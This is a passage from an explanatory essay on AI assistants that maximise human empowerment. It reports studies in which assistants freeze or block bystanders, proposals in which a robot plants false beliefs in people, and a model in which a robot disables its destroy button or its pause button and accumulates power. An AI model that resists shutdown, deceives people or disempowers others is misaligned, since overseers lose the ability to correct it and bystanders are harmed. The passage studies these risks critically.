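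The doctor who gives a drug mainly to severely ill patients has about 0.007 bits of control over recovery, but an assistant whose records omitted severity would estimate 0.11 bits. If it had to choose between keeping the drug in stock and buying equipment that would give her 0.05 bits of real control, it would choose the drug.

Mistakes about causal structure can also lead an assistant to withhold help. In the room where a wall switch directly powers both a lamp and a fan, giving someone a battery for the lamp raises her empowerment from 1 bit to 2. An assistant that wrongly believed the lamp's light drove the fan would expect the battery to add nothing. Uncertainty can have the same effect, just as it makes unexplored places look worthless to an agent seeking its own control. An assistant that can't predict what the controls on a sewing machine do might clear the machine away to give its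 owner more room.

The assistant also has to estimate what the person knows how to do. If she thinks a dimmer's scale runs the opposite way, her true empowerment is already 2 bits, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to correct her. Heitzig and Potham's measure is closer to achievable control. By that measure, her power over the brightness would rise when she learned the scale, so a robot with their objective would have a reason to teach her.

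However, their measure needs an accurate estimate of her skill. Suppose she chooses from a menu and is eight times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the best menu under their formula has about seven items.

| The assistant thinks the right item is | Items it offers | How often she gets the one she wants, if it is offered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as likely as each wrong one | 2 | 89% |
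| 8 times as likely (correct) | 7 | 57% |
| 50 times as likely | 49 | 14% |

An assistant that overestimates how well a person chooses will give her more options than she can handle. If it underestimates her, it will leave out most of what she might have wanted, and she will look very successful only because so few options remain. Standard empowerment ignores her mistakes, so it would always favour giving her the most options.

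An AI with a correct model of people may still be dishonest. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them less able to attain their goals, for example when everyone does better by trusting the others. They propose adding a penalty for such false beliefs.

### The people nearby

An assistant that empowers one person may reduce someone else's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer and serve the user's goal. They checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row below covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

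| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: empowering the user | Bystander lost control: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant blocked the bystander's way or stood on the bystander's goal. In the last row, the assistant using goal inference repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements made it harder to help the user reach their goal, whereas the empowerment calculation already treated those movements as random.

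The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these cases look worse than they are. A bystander who starts trapped in a corner may get out when a random assistant happens to move the box. An assistant that ignores the box then counts as disempowering the bystander, even though he would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly fewer goals, and the designer had to decide how much each person's control should count.

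Heitzig and Potham answer that question with a formula that favours whoever has least. It combines individual powers as

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is person h's power and a larger ξ gives more protection to the weakest. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1, while two people with 3 bits and 1 bit score only 0.68. If each starts with 1 bit, no gain for one can make up for taking the other's last bit. A robot that used this formula would have a strong reason not to trap a bystander, but it would need a model of every bystander's goals and abilities.

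### Whether the assistant would still seek control

An assistant that maximises human empowerment gets no direct reward for its own survival, but it can't help anyone once it stops working. Salge and Polani conjecture that, over a long enough horizon, both obedience and self-preservation would follow from maximising human empowerment alone.

Heitzig and Potham examine this in a simple model where a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. They find that for most settings the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button. Suppose the person has 5 bits of power with the robot's help and 3 without. Disabling the destroy button takes away at most 1 bit of choice now, while pressing it would make her lose 2 bits permanently. Destroying the robot is irreversible, so the robot prevents it for the same reason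 that the writer's assistant held back the novel.

The robot will also disable the pause button if it expects her to use it too often, or if she depends too much on its help. The more useful the robot is, or believes it is, the stronger its reason to resist. It has no such reason if it expects her to do better without it, but that depends on its own estimate. To reduce people's dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against human power. They don't regard its resistance to destruction as clearly undesirable, since it resists only when people benefit by their measure. This defence is weakest when the measure or the robot's model is wrong, and people would need the button most in those cases.

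The robot could also gain power without trying to. If it shares its research but only it can understand some of the results, its abilities may grow faster than anyone else's.

The objective does set one limit on this. Salge and Polani point out that when one agent fully controls something, another can't control it independently. An assistant that took over someone's bank account and ignored her instructions would reduce her empowerment. But if it followed her instructions consistently, its resources would count as hers under the formula, so it would still have a reason to acquire more.

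Her ability to use those resources depends on what she knows. A robot that can put a factory into any of a thousand distinguishable states, each in response to a different command, can raise her empowerment by up to 10 bits even if she has never learned the commands. If we instead measure which goals she can attain, the robot adds almost nothing until she learns the commands.
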